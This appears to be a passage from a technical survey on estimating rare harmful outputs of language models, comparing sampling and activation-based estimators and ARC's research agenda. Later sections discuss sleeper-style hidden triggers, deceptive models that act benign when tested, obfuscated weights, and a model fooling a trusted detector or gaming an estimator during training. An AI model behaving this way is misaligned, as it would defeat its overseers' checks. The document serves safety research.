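Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for neutral comparisons, about 2 for monitoring a product, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. High values can favor methods that grossly overestimate. At α = 3 without a rarity premium, the penalty for an overestimate never exceeds 0.5, so a method that reported a probability of 1 for every token would score very well.

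### Calibration and the 2024 results

Wu and Hilton's samplers and QLD often returned zero, which would have made their average losses infinite. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate q with

a·q^c + b,

and fitted the three constants to tokens of known probability. GLD had its own four-parameter formula, described earlier.

This calibration can correct large errors. Suppose a method estimates 10⁻⁴ for a token whose true probability is 10⁻⁵, and 10⁻⁶ for one whose true probability is 10⁻⁹. The first estimate is ten times too high and the second is a thousand times too high. Setting a = 1,000, c = 2 and b = 0 corrects both exactly.

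Calibration also reduces the loss from estimates of zero. Suppose a sampler is exactly right for tokens with probabilities above 10⁻⁷ and returns zero for rarer ones. If the tokens' probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, it returns zero for half the tokens. But setting b to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and leaving the estimates otherwise unchanged gives it a loss of about 0.4, far lower than any method achieved in the 2024 test.

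A user who doesn't know the probabilities of rare tokens could fit the constants only on tokens that appear often enough to count, and those constants would then have to hold at probabilities thousands of times lower.

The table shows the average calibrated losses over the eight input distributions.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
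| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Naive sampling returns zero for nearly every token, and calibration turns those zeros into a single constant, so the constant guess represents naive sampling here. The constant guess's loss mainly reflects the range of token probabilities in the test. If those probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the best constant would have a loss of about 2.4.

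QLD's loss was 32% lower than the constant guess's on the one-layer model but only 18% lower on the four-layer model. The reduction from ITGIS also shrank with depth, from 45% to 27%, while MHIS did best on the deepest model, where it reduced the loss by 44%. ARC's explanation is that larger models are harder to approximate with linear functions and more often respond to combinations of tokens. The scores also varied considerably between input types.

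Even the best average losses are consistent with large errors. MHIS's loss of 1.48 on the four-layer model is what a method would get if its estimates for every token were 11 times too high, or 3.8 times too low.

In the forum discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a contributor to ARC's research programme called the ranking "a negative result about our agenda", because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. The contributor added that these were first experiments and not conclusive. In his October 2025 talk, Hilton still considered methods that use a model's internals more promising than those that only observe its behaviour.

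### The 2026 results without calibration

Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates on the same benchmark. They took the samplers' temperatures from Wu and Hilton and used the corrected QLD code. The original code put the tolerance on the wrong side of the boundary, so its search for the shortest accepting vector treated points just inside as outside.

With α = 1.5, which punishes both directions about equally, the average losses were:

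| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

The samplers scored badly because many of their estimates were zero, especially for the rarest tokens. QLD and GA-AMLS avoided such zeros but were also inaccurate. A method that was wrong by a factor of about 110 on every token would have a loss of 17, and one that was wrong by a factor of about 1,300 would have a loss of 67. Typical errors were probably smaller, since a few very large errors can dominate this kind of average.

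Guessing 10⁻⁷ for every token would give a loss of only about 4.6 on tokens with probabilities spread evenly from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. No method did that well on any combination of model and input distribution; the lowest loss was 6.2, by GA-AMLS on "colon" in the one-layer model. The comparison favors the constant guess, because choosing it requires knowing the range of probabilities tested, whereas the methods would have to work for a token of any probability. Still, the raw estimates were less accurate than a rough guess at the order of magnitude.

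The losses vary widely by input type, which the averages don't show. GA-AMLS had a lower loss than QLD in 20 of the 24 combinations. The exceptions were "hex" and "english" on the two- and four-layer models. The two methods nearly tied on the two-layer model only because of "hex", where GA-AMLS had a loss of 273 and QLD had 66. On the other seven input types, their losses averaged 19 and 52, respectively.

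Which sampler did better also depended on the input. MHIS did better than ITGIS on "hex" at every depth, with a loss of 309 against 1,520 on the four-layer model. ITGIS did better on "spanish" at every depth, with 312 against 744 on the same model. On "icl", ITGIS's loss rose from 38 with one layer to 940 with four, while MHIS's fell from 219 to 39. This fits ARC's explanation, since a deeper model may be better at relating the final letter to the earlier words, and ITGIS cannot capture such a relation because it scores each token separately. ITGIS had the lowest loss of all four methods only once, on "icl" with the two-layer model, where its loss was 26 and GA-AMLS's was 29.

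### When underestimates cost more

For safety, reporting that a dangerous output is a thousand times rarer than it is seems worse than the opposite error. At α = 2, where the loss practically equals the Itakura–Saito loss, QLD overtakes GA-AMLS:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
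| GA-AMLS | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS's estimates are closer to the true values on average but vary more from token to token, and the loss heavily penalizes the very low ones. QLD's estimates are too high, which the loss penalizes less. On seven of the eight input types in the one-layer model, QLD's loss was between 3.8 and 6.2. A method that overestimated every token's probability by the same factor would get losses in this range if that factor were between 120 and 1,300.

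QLD tends to overestimate probabilities, but a user can't rely on it to do so for a particular token or kind of input. At α = 2, even an estimate of 1 for a one-in-a-billion token gives a loss of only about 20. QLD's loss on "hex" in the two-layer model was 14,600, so some of its estimates there must have been far too low. "Hex" accounts for about 90% of QLD's average loss on the two-layer model and 98% on the four-layer model.

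How much an overestimate matters also depends on what the user does with it. Someone comparing two versions of a model needs the errors to be similar for both. If the estimate is a thousand times too high, a user deciding whether to release a model may reject a safe one.

### Why the rankings are reversed

Calibration is the main cause of the difference between the 2024 and 2026 results. In 2024, it replaced the samplers' zeros with a reasonable floor, so their failures added little error and they could benefit from being accurate elsewhere. Calibration also removed much of QLD's bias, but QLD still did worse, so the samplers' estimates contained more information about which tokens were rarer. In 2026, nothing replaced the zeros, and the error they caused outweighed that advantage.

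The correction to QLD's code improved QLD but cannot explain the samplers' poor scores, since the samplers do not use that code. It is unclear how much the correction would have changed the 2024 ranking, because the 2026 scores reflect both the new code and the absence of calibration.

Wu and Hilton's scores measure how useful a method's output is to someone who already knows how it relates to the true probabilities, while Parulekar and Liu's measure how wrong someone would be if they treated the output as the true probability. Parulekar and Liu's 2026 scoring is more realistic, because a user with a deployed model normally doesn't know that relationship and has to use the output as it is.

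However, the samplers' losses depend on the shift ε. At α = 1.5, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 2√(p/ε), so increasing ε a hundredfold reduces that loss about tenfold. Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude. With α = 1.5, GA-AMLS kept its lead on the one- and four-layer models and its near-tie with QLD on the two-layer model throughout this range. The samplers' losses fell steeply as ε grew, and at the largest values their position relative to the other methods changed.

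The loss also treats a zero as if the user believed it. In practice, a zero from an importance sampler shows the user that it found nothing, and they could turn to another method. The user can't tell from a QLD estimate alone that it is a thousand times too high. The samplers might also return fewer zeros at other temperatures, since Wu and Hilton chose their temperatures for the 2024 test.

### Noise in the reference values

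The reference probabilities are least certain for the rarest tokens. Their relative standard error is about 48% at a probability of 10⁻⁹, 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 4.8% at 10⁻⁷. These errors are much smaller than the methods' errors. At 10⁻⁹, noise in the reference would give a perfect estimate an average loss of only about 0.1 under either the Itakura–Saito loss or the SPB loss with α = 1.5.

The noise matters more for close comparisons, so Parulekar and Liu grouped the targets by the number of hits in the reference runs. The table gives the average losses at α = 1.5, with QLD first and GA-AMLS second in each pair.

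| Reference hits | Approximate probability | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 1.2 to 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 139 / 18 | 108 / 18 | 95 / 19 |
| 20 to 49 | 0.5 to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 96 / 19 | 76 / 17 | 72 / 16 |
| 50 to 199 | 1.2 to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 73 / 16 | 51 / 21 | 45 / 12 |
| 200 to 1,999 | 0.5 to 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 34 / 21 | 36 / 28 | 33 / 20 |
| 2,000 or more | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 14 / 13 | 15 / 89 | 10 / 31 |

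QLD's loss grows steadily as tokens become rarer, because its overestimates get larger. GA-AMLS has a fairly constant loss except among the most common tokens, where it does much worse than QLD on the two deeper models.

This pattern explains the effect of removing the noisiest targets. Requiring at least 20 reference hits excludes 1,310 of the 5,926 targets, and requiring at least 50 excludes 2,028. On the two-layer model, averaged over individual tokens, GA-AMLS has a lower loss than QLD when all targets are included (40 against 53). QLD has the lower loss when targets need at least 20 hits (38 against 45) or at least 50 (31 against 51). On the other two models, GA-AMLS still has the lower loss with the 50-hit minimum, at 17 against 37 on the one-layer model and 23 against 27 on the four-layer model.

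The filter removes the rarest tokens, on which QLD is least accurate, so the change does not mean that GA-AMLS's lead was due to noise. Among tokens with 50 to 199 hits, where the reference error is at most about 14%, GA-AMLS still has a much lower loss than QLD on all three models. It also stays ahead after filtering if a rarity premium of 1 or 2 gives the remaining rare tokens more weight. Parulekar and Liu conclude that its advantage is mainly on very rare events and do not claim that it is better throughout.

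The loss itself may contribute to the pattern. The shift ε caps the loss from an underestimate, and this cap is about a hundred times lower for a token with probability 10⁻⁹ than for one with probability 10⁻⁵. Overestimates have no comparable cap. The loss therefore penalizes GA-AMLS much less for severely underestimating a very rare token than for doing the same with a more common one. This does not fully explain GA-AMLS's lead, because GA-AMLS also beat QLD on all three models under the squared error of the logarithm, which has no such cap.

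### Cost per target

On the two-layer model, one estimate took 1.33 seconds with QLD, 72 with ITGIS, 132 with MHIS, and 408 with GA-AMLS. At these rates, the whole benchmark would take about five days with ITGIS and nine with MHIS.

Parulekar and Liu count 2.3 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations per target for ITGIS and 6.9 × 10¹³ for MHIS. Only the MHIS count includes the backward passes, which compute the gradients. A backward pass usually takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so the two samplers probably use similar amounts of computation.

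QLD needs relatively little computation, partly because it reuses the same recorded activations for every target token. Recording them takes roughly 2 × 10¹³ operations, and each target then adds 3.3 × 10¹². QLD needs a little over a third as many operations as MHIS for a single target. The fraction falls to about a twentieth for 256 targets, because MHIS has to start again for each one.

Wu and Hilton gave each method about the same number of model runs per target and did not give QLD extra samples in place of the runs that this reuse avoids. Extra samples might not have changed the ranking, since QLD's performance levelled off below that of importance sampling in their larger runs. The reuse is most valuable for screening thousands of tokens when the suspicious ones can then be examined with a more accurate method.

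In 2026, GA-AMLS instead had the advantage in computation. It also reuses stored activations, but still took about 40 times as many operations per target as MHIS, so part of its lead over the samplers may come from extra computation. With 40 times as many runs, the samplers would probably have found hits for some of the tokens for which they returned zero.

Better samplers might also change the comparison. ARC calls ITGIS and MHIS relatively simple and suggests that more advanced methods, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have outperformed them. That method builds many texts token by token and copies the partial texts that seem most likely to lead to the event. Wu and Hilton did not implement it because they were more interested in activation extrapolation.

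More recent samplers work with whole responses to a fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that 1,000 importance samples gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples for most of the harmful queries tested. The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues samples only from the original model, so it needs no separate proposal distribution and its hits are real model outputs. It regularly shifts its sampling effort towards unfinished responses that appear, from their internal representations, to be approaching the rare event.

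## Estimating without a triggering input, and training on the estimate

Importance sampling can return a positive estimate only if it finds an input that produces the event. Wu and Hilton point out that this makes importance sampling at least as hard as red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Activation extrapolation does not need to find such an input, which is their main reason for pursuing it despite its worse results on their benchmark. They also argue that developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of a harmful output, even if nobody has seen the model produce one.

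### The output of a hash function

Wu and Hilton consider a model that applies SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, to its input and outputs the resulting string of 256 bits. The string is quick to compute, but nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen string. An importance sampler would find no such input and would return an estimate of zero. Near misses would not guide its search, because changing one bit of the input changes about half of the output bits.

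Treating the output as random gives the chosen string a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷⁸, because there are 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. If the inputs are random 512-bit strings, about 2²⁵⁶ of them lead to each output. For a function that behaves randomly, that count would vary by only about 2¹²⁸ between outputs, so the estimate would be almost exact. With 256-bit inputs, each output would have one matching input on average. The estimate would be exactly right for the roughly 37% of outputs that have one matching input, and wrong for the other 63%, which have none or several. It would still be the best guess for someone who cannot invert the function.

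Sampling can give the same answer. A researcher could run the model 65,536 times, measure how often each output bit matches the chosen string, and multiply the 256 frequencies. If the bits are independent, the result has a relative error of about 6%. QLD would fail here because it splits each activation into two parts, and the 4.3 billion pairs it could form from these samples would almost certainly include no match. The example therefore supports the presumption of independence more than it supports the methods Wu and Hilton tested.

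### A signal that tests do not contain

In his 2025 talk, Hilton described a model that checks every input for signs of the current year. It behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president.

Hilton suggests that testers randomise the details they cannot predict. Most of the resulting articles would fail the model's checks, but a few might pass. Suppose that three neurons each check a different detail, that each neuron fires on one in 1,000 of these articles, and that the model misbehaves when all three fire. If the details vary independently, this happens once in a billion articles, so testers would probably never see it. But an estimator that identified the three neurons' role could measure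 how often each one fires and multiply the frequencies.

Under this proposal, the red team only has to supply a distribution that includes a triggering input. In a 2024 essay for the Alignment Research Center, Xu makes the same shift by treating the red team's procedure as a distribution and asking how likely it is to succeed.

Xu also argues that such an estimate need not be accurate. Catastrophic actions are complex, so a benign model would hardly ever take one by accident, while a model that only pretends to be benign would sometimes mistake a test for real use and take one. If the probabilities were 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻¹², the estimates could each be wrong by a factor of a million and still distinguish the two models.

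### Lowering the estimate in training

If the estimate p̂ is a differentiable function of the model's weights θ, gradient descent can reduce it. For example, a developer could minimise

L(θ) + λ ln p̂(θ),

where L is the ordinary training loss and λ sets how much the rare event counts. The logarithm keeps the gradient from becoming negligible when p̂ is tiny.

Training on an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond differently to them. Only these inputs contribute to the estimate, so if the sampler finds none, there is nothing to train on. Conversely, any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if one can calculate the weights D(x)/R(x). Wu and Hilton turned a jailbreak algorithm into MHIS this way.

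Activation extrapolation has no counterpart among red-teaming methods. GLD's estimate depends on the mean and standard deviation of the logit margin, so its gradient can be computed from ordinary inputs. If the margin has mean −10 and standard deviation 2, lowering the mean to −11 with the same standard deviation reduces the estimate from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, even if the target token never appears. QLD would need an adjustment before training on its estimate, because it counts synthetic hits and a count changes in jumps.

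With moment propagation, the gradient passes back through the means and covariances of every layer. Xu describes using the Gaussian version with two opposing optimisers. One adjusts the mean and covariance of the inputs to maximise the estimated probability of a catastrophe, and the other adjusts the model's weights to minimise it. Latent adversarial training, an existing technique, also avoids searching for inputs, but it searches for harmful changes to the activations instead.

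The potential benefit is greatest when an event is very rare and very harmful. Suppose it occurs on one training input in a billion. Ordinary training on 100 million inputs has about a 10% chance of including it, so the model probably never learns to avoid it. Wu and colleagues argue that training on a calculated loss could account for such an event before it happens.

They tested the basic mechanism with distillation, training a student network to reproduce a teacher network's outputs. The teacher had random weights and width 16, the student had width 8, and both had four hidden layers. They used cumulant propagation to calculate the student's expected loss over all inputs and gradient descent to reduce it. For comparison, they trained another student in the usual way on random samples, with a similar amount of computation per step.

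Training on the calculated loss worked well but was slightly less efficient than training on samples. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because their accuracy guarantees cover random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. The networks were also very narrow, whereas cumulant propagation is most accurate in wide ones. The gradients were good enough to train a small network, but the experiment used an average loss and didn't test a rare event.

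### The matching sampling conjecture

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a post by Eric Neyman, proposes a general reason to expect methods of this kind to succeed. Its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that whatever naive sampling can estimate, a calculation based on the network's structure can estimate at least as well. More precisely, every network architecture has an estimator, and every set of weights has an explanation of its structure, that together meet four conditions:

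- The explanation is no longer than the list of weights, up to a constant factor.
- The estimator takes no more time than N runs of the network, again up to a constant factor.
- Its mean squared error is no larger than that of averaging N random runs.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it reasons from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

The explanation is meant for an algorithm, and people may not be able to understand it. The network also receives a second input, called the context, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer. The estimator has to give the average output for a randomly chosen context, and the error condition applies on average over contexts.

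The last condition has no formal definition, but Neyman illustrates it with a network that takes n-bit inputs. Suppose a rough calculation gives an average output of 0, and the estimator then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Naive sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would estimate 100/2ⁿ, counting only the inputs it had checked, unless the explanation gave a reason why the other inputs should also produce 1.

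The case for the conjecture is that a result too unlikely to be chance must have a cause, which an explanation can describe. Neyman considers a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple calculation predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If only ten of the bits affect the output, an explanation that identified them would let the estimator check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact percentage.

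In another of Neyman's examples, a catastrophe occurs only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so naive sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it once. Neyman calculates that estimating the conditions separately takes about three million runs. That is optimistic, since a million runs per condition produce one hit on average, and there is about a 75% chance that at least one condition gets no hits. With 100 million runs per condition, the product would have a relative error of about 17%, and the total of 300 million runs would still be far fewer than 10¹⁸.

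The saving depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. David Matolcsi (2025), a former researcher at the centre, gives the example of a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in two of 10,000 prompts, independence implies a joint probability of 8 × 10⁻¹². If the properties always occur together, the true probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, 25 million times higher. The correlation comes from how people write, so the model's weights may contain no information about it.

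An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. Neyman therefore adds a version of the conjecture in which a second algorithm has access to the training process and builds the explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time. If building the explanation took as long as training, the total time would double. Wu and colleagues restate the conjecture on the condition that the training process is accessible, and they call it bold. The conjecture would imply, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

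The conjecture implies little about rare events. If p is far below 1/N, an estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p², which is less than naive sampling's p/N. It would meet the error condition but be useless for estimating low probabilities. Neyman hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit.

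A reader of the post objected that naive sampling is a weak standard, since importance sampling also exploits structure and could use these methods to find better proposal distributions. The reply was that the conjecture nearly covers importance sampling too. A sampler is a program that turns random numbers into an estimate, so one can treat it as the network whose average output is to be estimated. A mechanistic estimator would then have to match the sampler's accuracy in the same time. The argument has a technical gap, but if it holds, an estimator could not meet the conjecture's standard by answering zero when a good importance sampler exists.

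By late 2025, the Alignment Research Center had an algorithm that estimates how often a random vector falls in the overlap of randomly chosen half-spaces, and it is competitive with sampling. This problem resembles finding the probability of an acceptance region. But the half-spaces for a target token come from a trained unembedding matrix, and the center listed learned half-spaces as an open problem.

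### Triggers that stay hidden

A trigger may leave no trace in activations recorded on ordinary inputs, as in the earlier example of a secret phrase. A broader input distribution helps only if it makes parts of the trigger vary. Matolcsi doubts that testers can construct such distributions, because every sample would have to look realistic and they would have to guess what kind of situation might cause misbehaviour. When a listener raised a similar concern, Hilton replied that any form of adversarial training requires someone to think of plausible situations.

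Some triggers could be practically impossible to include. Matolcsi discusses an old example of Paul Christiano's, in which a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has been able to factorise. The model could easily check proposed factors by multiplying them. Each factor has about 1,024 bits, so a random string of that length has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ of being one of them. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would be negligible, and the training signal would be too small to distinguish from noise.

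A possible remedy is to describe the distribution without being able to sample from it. Hilton's example is "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros", which describes them precisely even though nobody can produce one. Neyman likewise writes that the method must handle distributions that are infeasible to sample from, so that developers could remove the RSA-2048 behaviour without knowing the factors. Matolcsi knew of no worked-out proposal for doing this.

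The weights may also conceal the trigger. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, inspecting them after training would be hopeless. The center proposes monitoring training and recording each structure as it forms.

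Xu uses a logic puzzle to explain why the training history matters. In the puzzle, a model acts catastrophically when its input satisfies 400 clauses, each of which rules out one of the eight possible settings of three yes/no variables. Finding such an input may be infeasible, but if the clauses were chosen at random, a reasonable estimate of the probability that a random input satisfies them all is (7/8)⁴⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻²⁴. If training selected clauses that are easy to satisfy together, this estimate could be far too low, but the training process would contain evidence of the selection.

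The centre therefore aims for estimates that take into account any information about a trigger in the model or its training process. After a year there, Matolcsi could not explain what this standard means for information that is only implicit in the weights. If the model explicitly reasons about when its signal will appear, the task becomes extracting a belief that the model may conceal. Matolcsi does not see how propagating distributions through layers would help with that.

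### Exploiting errors in the estimate

Training against an estimate can lower the estimate without lowering the true probability. In the earlier "icl" example, nearly all of a word's true probability comes from one favourable final letter. Suppose training reduces the standard deviation of the margin after the other 25 letters from 1.5 to 0.5 and changes nothing else. GLD's estimate falls from 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, but the true probability stays at 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

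Importance sampling has a similar weakness, since making harmful inputs harder to find also lowers its estimate. But the harmful inputs it finds cause real failures, so training on them corrects something the model actually does, whereas a synthetic activation or a fitted tail may not correspond to any real failure.

Matolcsi lists this kind of exploitation among the main obstacles, and the Alignment Research Center accepts that its plan requires an estimator that stays accurate while a model is optimised against it. Matolcsi still thinks the estimate is more promising as a training signal than as a measure of probability. Even a rough estimate could improve on ordinary adversarial training if lowering it made the model safer in practice, and researchers could test this with much simpler tools than the centre has in mind.

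### Fooling the detector

Formally defining an event as complex as a catastrophe requires a detector, and the estimate covers only what that detector recognises. Xu's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector and give it advantages over the model it checks. It could have more time, question the model about each part of a proposed action, run experiments, and flag anything it does not understand.

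The detector does not have to catch every catastrophe. If a model acts catastrophically on one input in a million and the detector flags one such action in a million, the measured probability is 10⁻¹². That is a million times too low, but it could still be far above the probability measured for a benign model. The plan fails if a capable model can take harmful actions that the detector can never recognise. It also fails if harmless actions trigger false alarms more often than a deceptive model makes mistakes, because benign and deceptive models then look the same.

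The centre's proposed solution is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would examine why an output looks safe. In Neyman's outline, a second function A equals 1 when the detector C reports no catastrophe but for an unusual reason, such as the model choosing its output to deceive the detector. Training would then minimise the average of max(C, A), so fooling the detector would also count as a failure. According to the centre's more recent overview, this work is mostly on hold, and nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture.

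## Trained networks, realistic prompts and full responses

A deployed language model differs from the tested cases in four ways. Its weights are trained, whereas cumulant propagation beat sampling on random weights. It has attention and normalisation layers, which multilayer perceptrons lack. Its prompts come from people instead of a formula. Its output is a long response instead of one token. Training and architecture mainly affect moment propagation, because activation extrapolation runs the model and records the resulting activations. The differences in prompts and responses affect both approaches.

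### Trained weights

Cumulant propagation tracks only low-order cumulants, because higher-order ones are small in wide random networks. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects an estimator would have to track them too.

Suppose five neurons each output 1 or −1 with equal probability, and training has linked them so that their product is always −1. Any four of them are independent, so all their cumulants up to the fourth order match those of five independent neurons. An estimator that stops at the fourth order therefore gives the same estimate in both cases. But five independent neurons would all output 1 on one input in 32, while the linked neurons never do, because their product would then be 1. The link appears in their joint fifth-order cumulant, which is −1, compared with about 1/65,000 for five different neurons in a random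 network of width 256. A network of this width has about 10¹² fifth-order cumulants, far too many to track without knowing which ones matter.

ARC proposes to give the estimator "advice", an extra input that specifies which cumulants to track, and to have a program update it at every training step. ARC compares this plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random. Updating the advice is the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder.

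The advice could describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. For example, if a weight matrix consisted of a few strong patterns plus noise, the advice would list the patterns, and the estimator would treat only the noise as random. ARC doubts that this works exactly as stated. A model might begin by computing a one-way function (easy to compute but hard to reverse) of its own weights. The important structure could then be in the function's output, where a description of the weights might miss it.

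A description can also be complete but too slow to use. The rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight of the game-playing network AlphaZero, but recovering the weights from them means repeating the training. ARC's 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, suggests that advice might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before. It also says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

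### Models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The models ARC has studied most receive a sequence of Gaussian random numbers and must output the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent networks that read one number at a time and update a small set of ReLU neurons after each. ARC tried to calculate each model's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as sampling could measure it.

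| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Model's accuracy | Calculation compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Much more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About equally efficient |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive calculation |

For the 10-parameter model, the calculation amounts to a low probability estimate of the model's error rate. With two input numbers, the correct answer changes at the line where they are equal. The model's boundary is tilted slightly from this line because two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. The model is wrong only in the two slivers between these boundaries, which together cover 1/2,048 of a radian. Gaussian inputs are equally likely in every direction, so the error rate is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate, and sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to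 match this estimate.

This analysis checks each region in which the model is linear. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so for the 32-parameter model ARC also had to use approximate symmetries. In the 432-parameter model, ARC worked out the approximate roles of 5 of the 16 neurons. For example, one stores the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and ARC could not turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the model's accuracy.

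ARC has posed this model as a public challenge, and says that matching sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo models would be a major research breakthrough. People did much of this analysis by hand, so it doesn't rule out success by an automatic method, which is what ARC ultimately wants. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director puts its chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. Those goals include automatically finding explanations of trained models and handling real-world data.

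### Attention and normalisation

An attention layer gives each position in the text a weighted average of vectors from other positions. The weights depend on the activations, so the layer multiplies activations together. Products of Gaussian quantities are not Gaussian and have much heavier tails. The product of two independent standard Gaussians has mean 0 and variance 1, but it exceeds 5 about once in 900 draws, nearly 4,000 times as often as a standard Gaussian does. Normalisation layers divide an activation vector by a measure of its size, so every output entry depends on all the input entries.

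Several recent works carry moments through these layers, mostly to measure how confident a model should be in its answer. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, track a mean and a variance for every activation entry. They compute the attention weights from the means alone and treat them as fixed. For normalisation, they replace the variance s² across an activation's D entries with its expected value,

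E[s²] = s²(μ) + (1 − 1/D)v̄,

where μ is the mean activation and v̄ is the average variance of an entry. The layer then divides by a constant, which is a linear step. Correction factors, fitted on separate data, absorb some of the error that builds up over the layers.

Wieczorek and colleagues' method takes two to three times as long as a single run of the model. On a visual reasoning test, it let a model answer 14.6% of questions while keeping the error rate at 0.5%, compared with 8.2% for an earlier variance propagation method. But they study uncertainty in the model's weights for one input at a time. Attention weights can change completely between prompts, and a rare output may depend on such a change. The method also ignores covariances, and leaving them out can cause very large errors in the tail. Wieczorek and colleagues leave text generation to future work.

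*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) offers two rules for attention. One treats the attention weights as fixed, and the other, which is slower, also propagates their variance. The paper calls full covariances intractable at a width of 4,096. The problem is worse for longer inputs. For 33 tokens at width 512, as in Wu and Hilton's "hex" inputs, a covariance matrix over all positions has about 143 million distinct entries, which a computer can easily store. For 1,000 tokens at width 4,096, it has about 8.4 trillion.

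*Kalman Bayesian Transformer* (2025) includes covariances between entries and approximates the softmax (the function that produces the attention weights) with a Taylor series. It is meant for fine-tuning a model on a stream of new data. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) propagates covariances between positions, but it averages over random weights and assumes that every position attends equally to all the others. This assumption makes attention a plain average, which avoids the difficulty that products cause.

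None of these four works estimates the probability of a rare output. ARC describes extending its work on multilayer perceptrons to transformers as future work.

### Prompts without a formula

Moment propagation needs a description of the input distribution, which we don't have for real prompts. Their tokens also depend on each other, unlike those in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. A second language model could generate the prompts instead, as ARC notes that the input distribution D can be the output distribution of a generative model. Each prompt would then have a computable probability, but the result would apply to real users only if the generated prompts resembled theirs.

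Another approach, which ARC's overview suggests, is to learn the input distribution from samples and then use the weights to calculate what the model does on those inputs. The model's behaviour needs to be calculated from the weights because training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to deceive them. Nobody has optimised users' questions in this way, so ARC considers it safe to learn about them from examples.

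For example, suppose the input is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation 1 and unknown mean, and the event occurs when the number exceeds a fixed threshold five standard deviations above the mean. With 10,000 samples, one can estimate the mean to within about 0.01, an error that changes the calculated probability by only about 5%. Counting events in those samples would almost certainly find none. However, this accuracy depends on the inputs being Gaussian. The assumption about the tail now concerns the inputs instead of the activations, and real prompts have no known family of distributions. ARC says it has spent very little time thinking concretely about this problem.

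Activation extrapolation needs only sampled prompts, so a developer could apply it to recorded conversations. But these would mix code, homework questions and many languages, which could worsen the grouping error described earlier.

### Random responses and the judge

Deployed models usually choose tokens at random, so a prompt that looks safe in one test may still lead to a harmful response later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested this with 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when it always picked the most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

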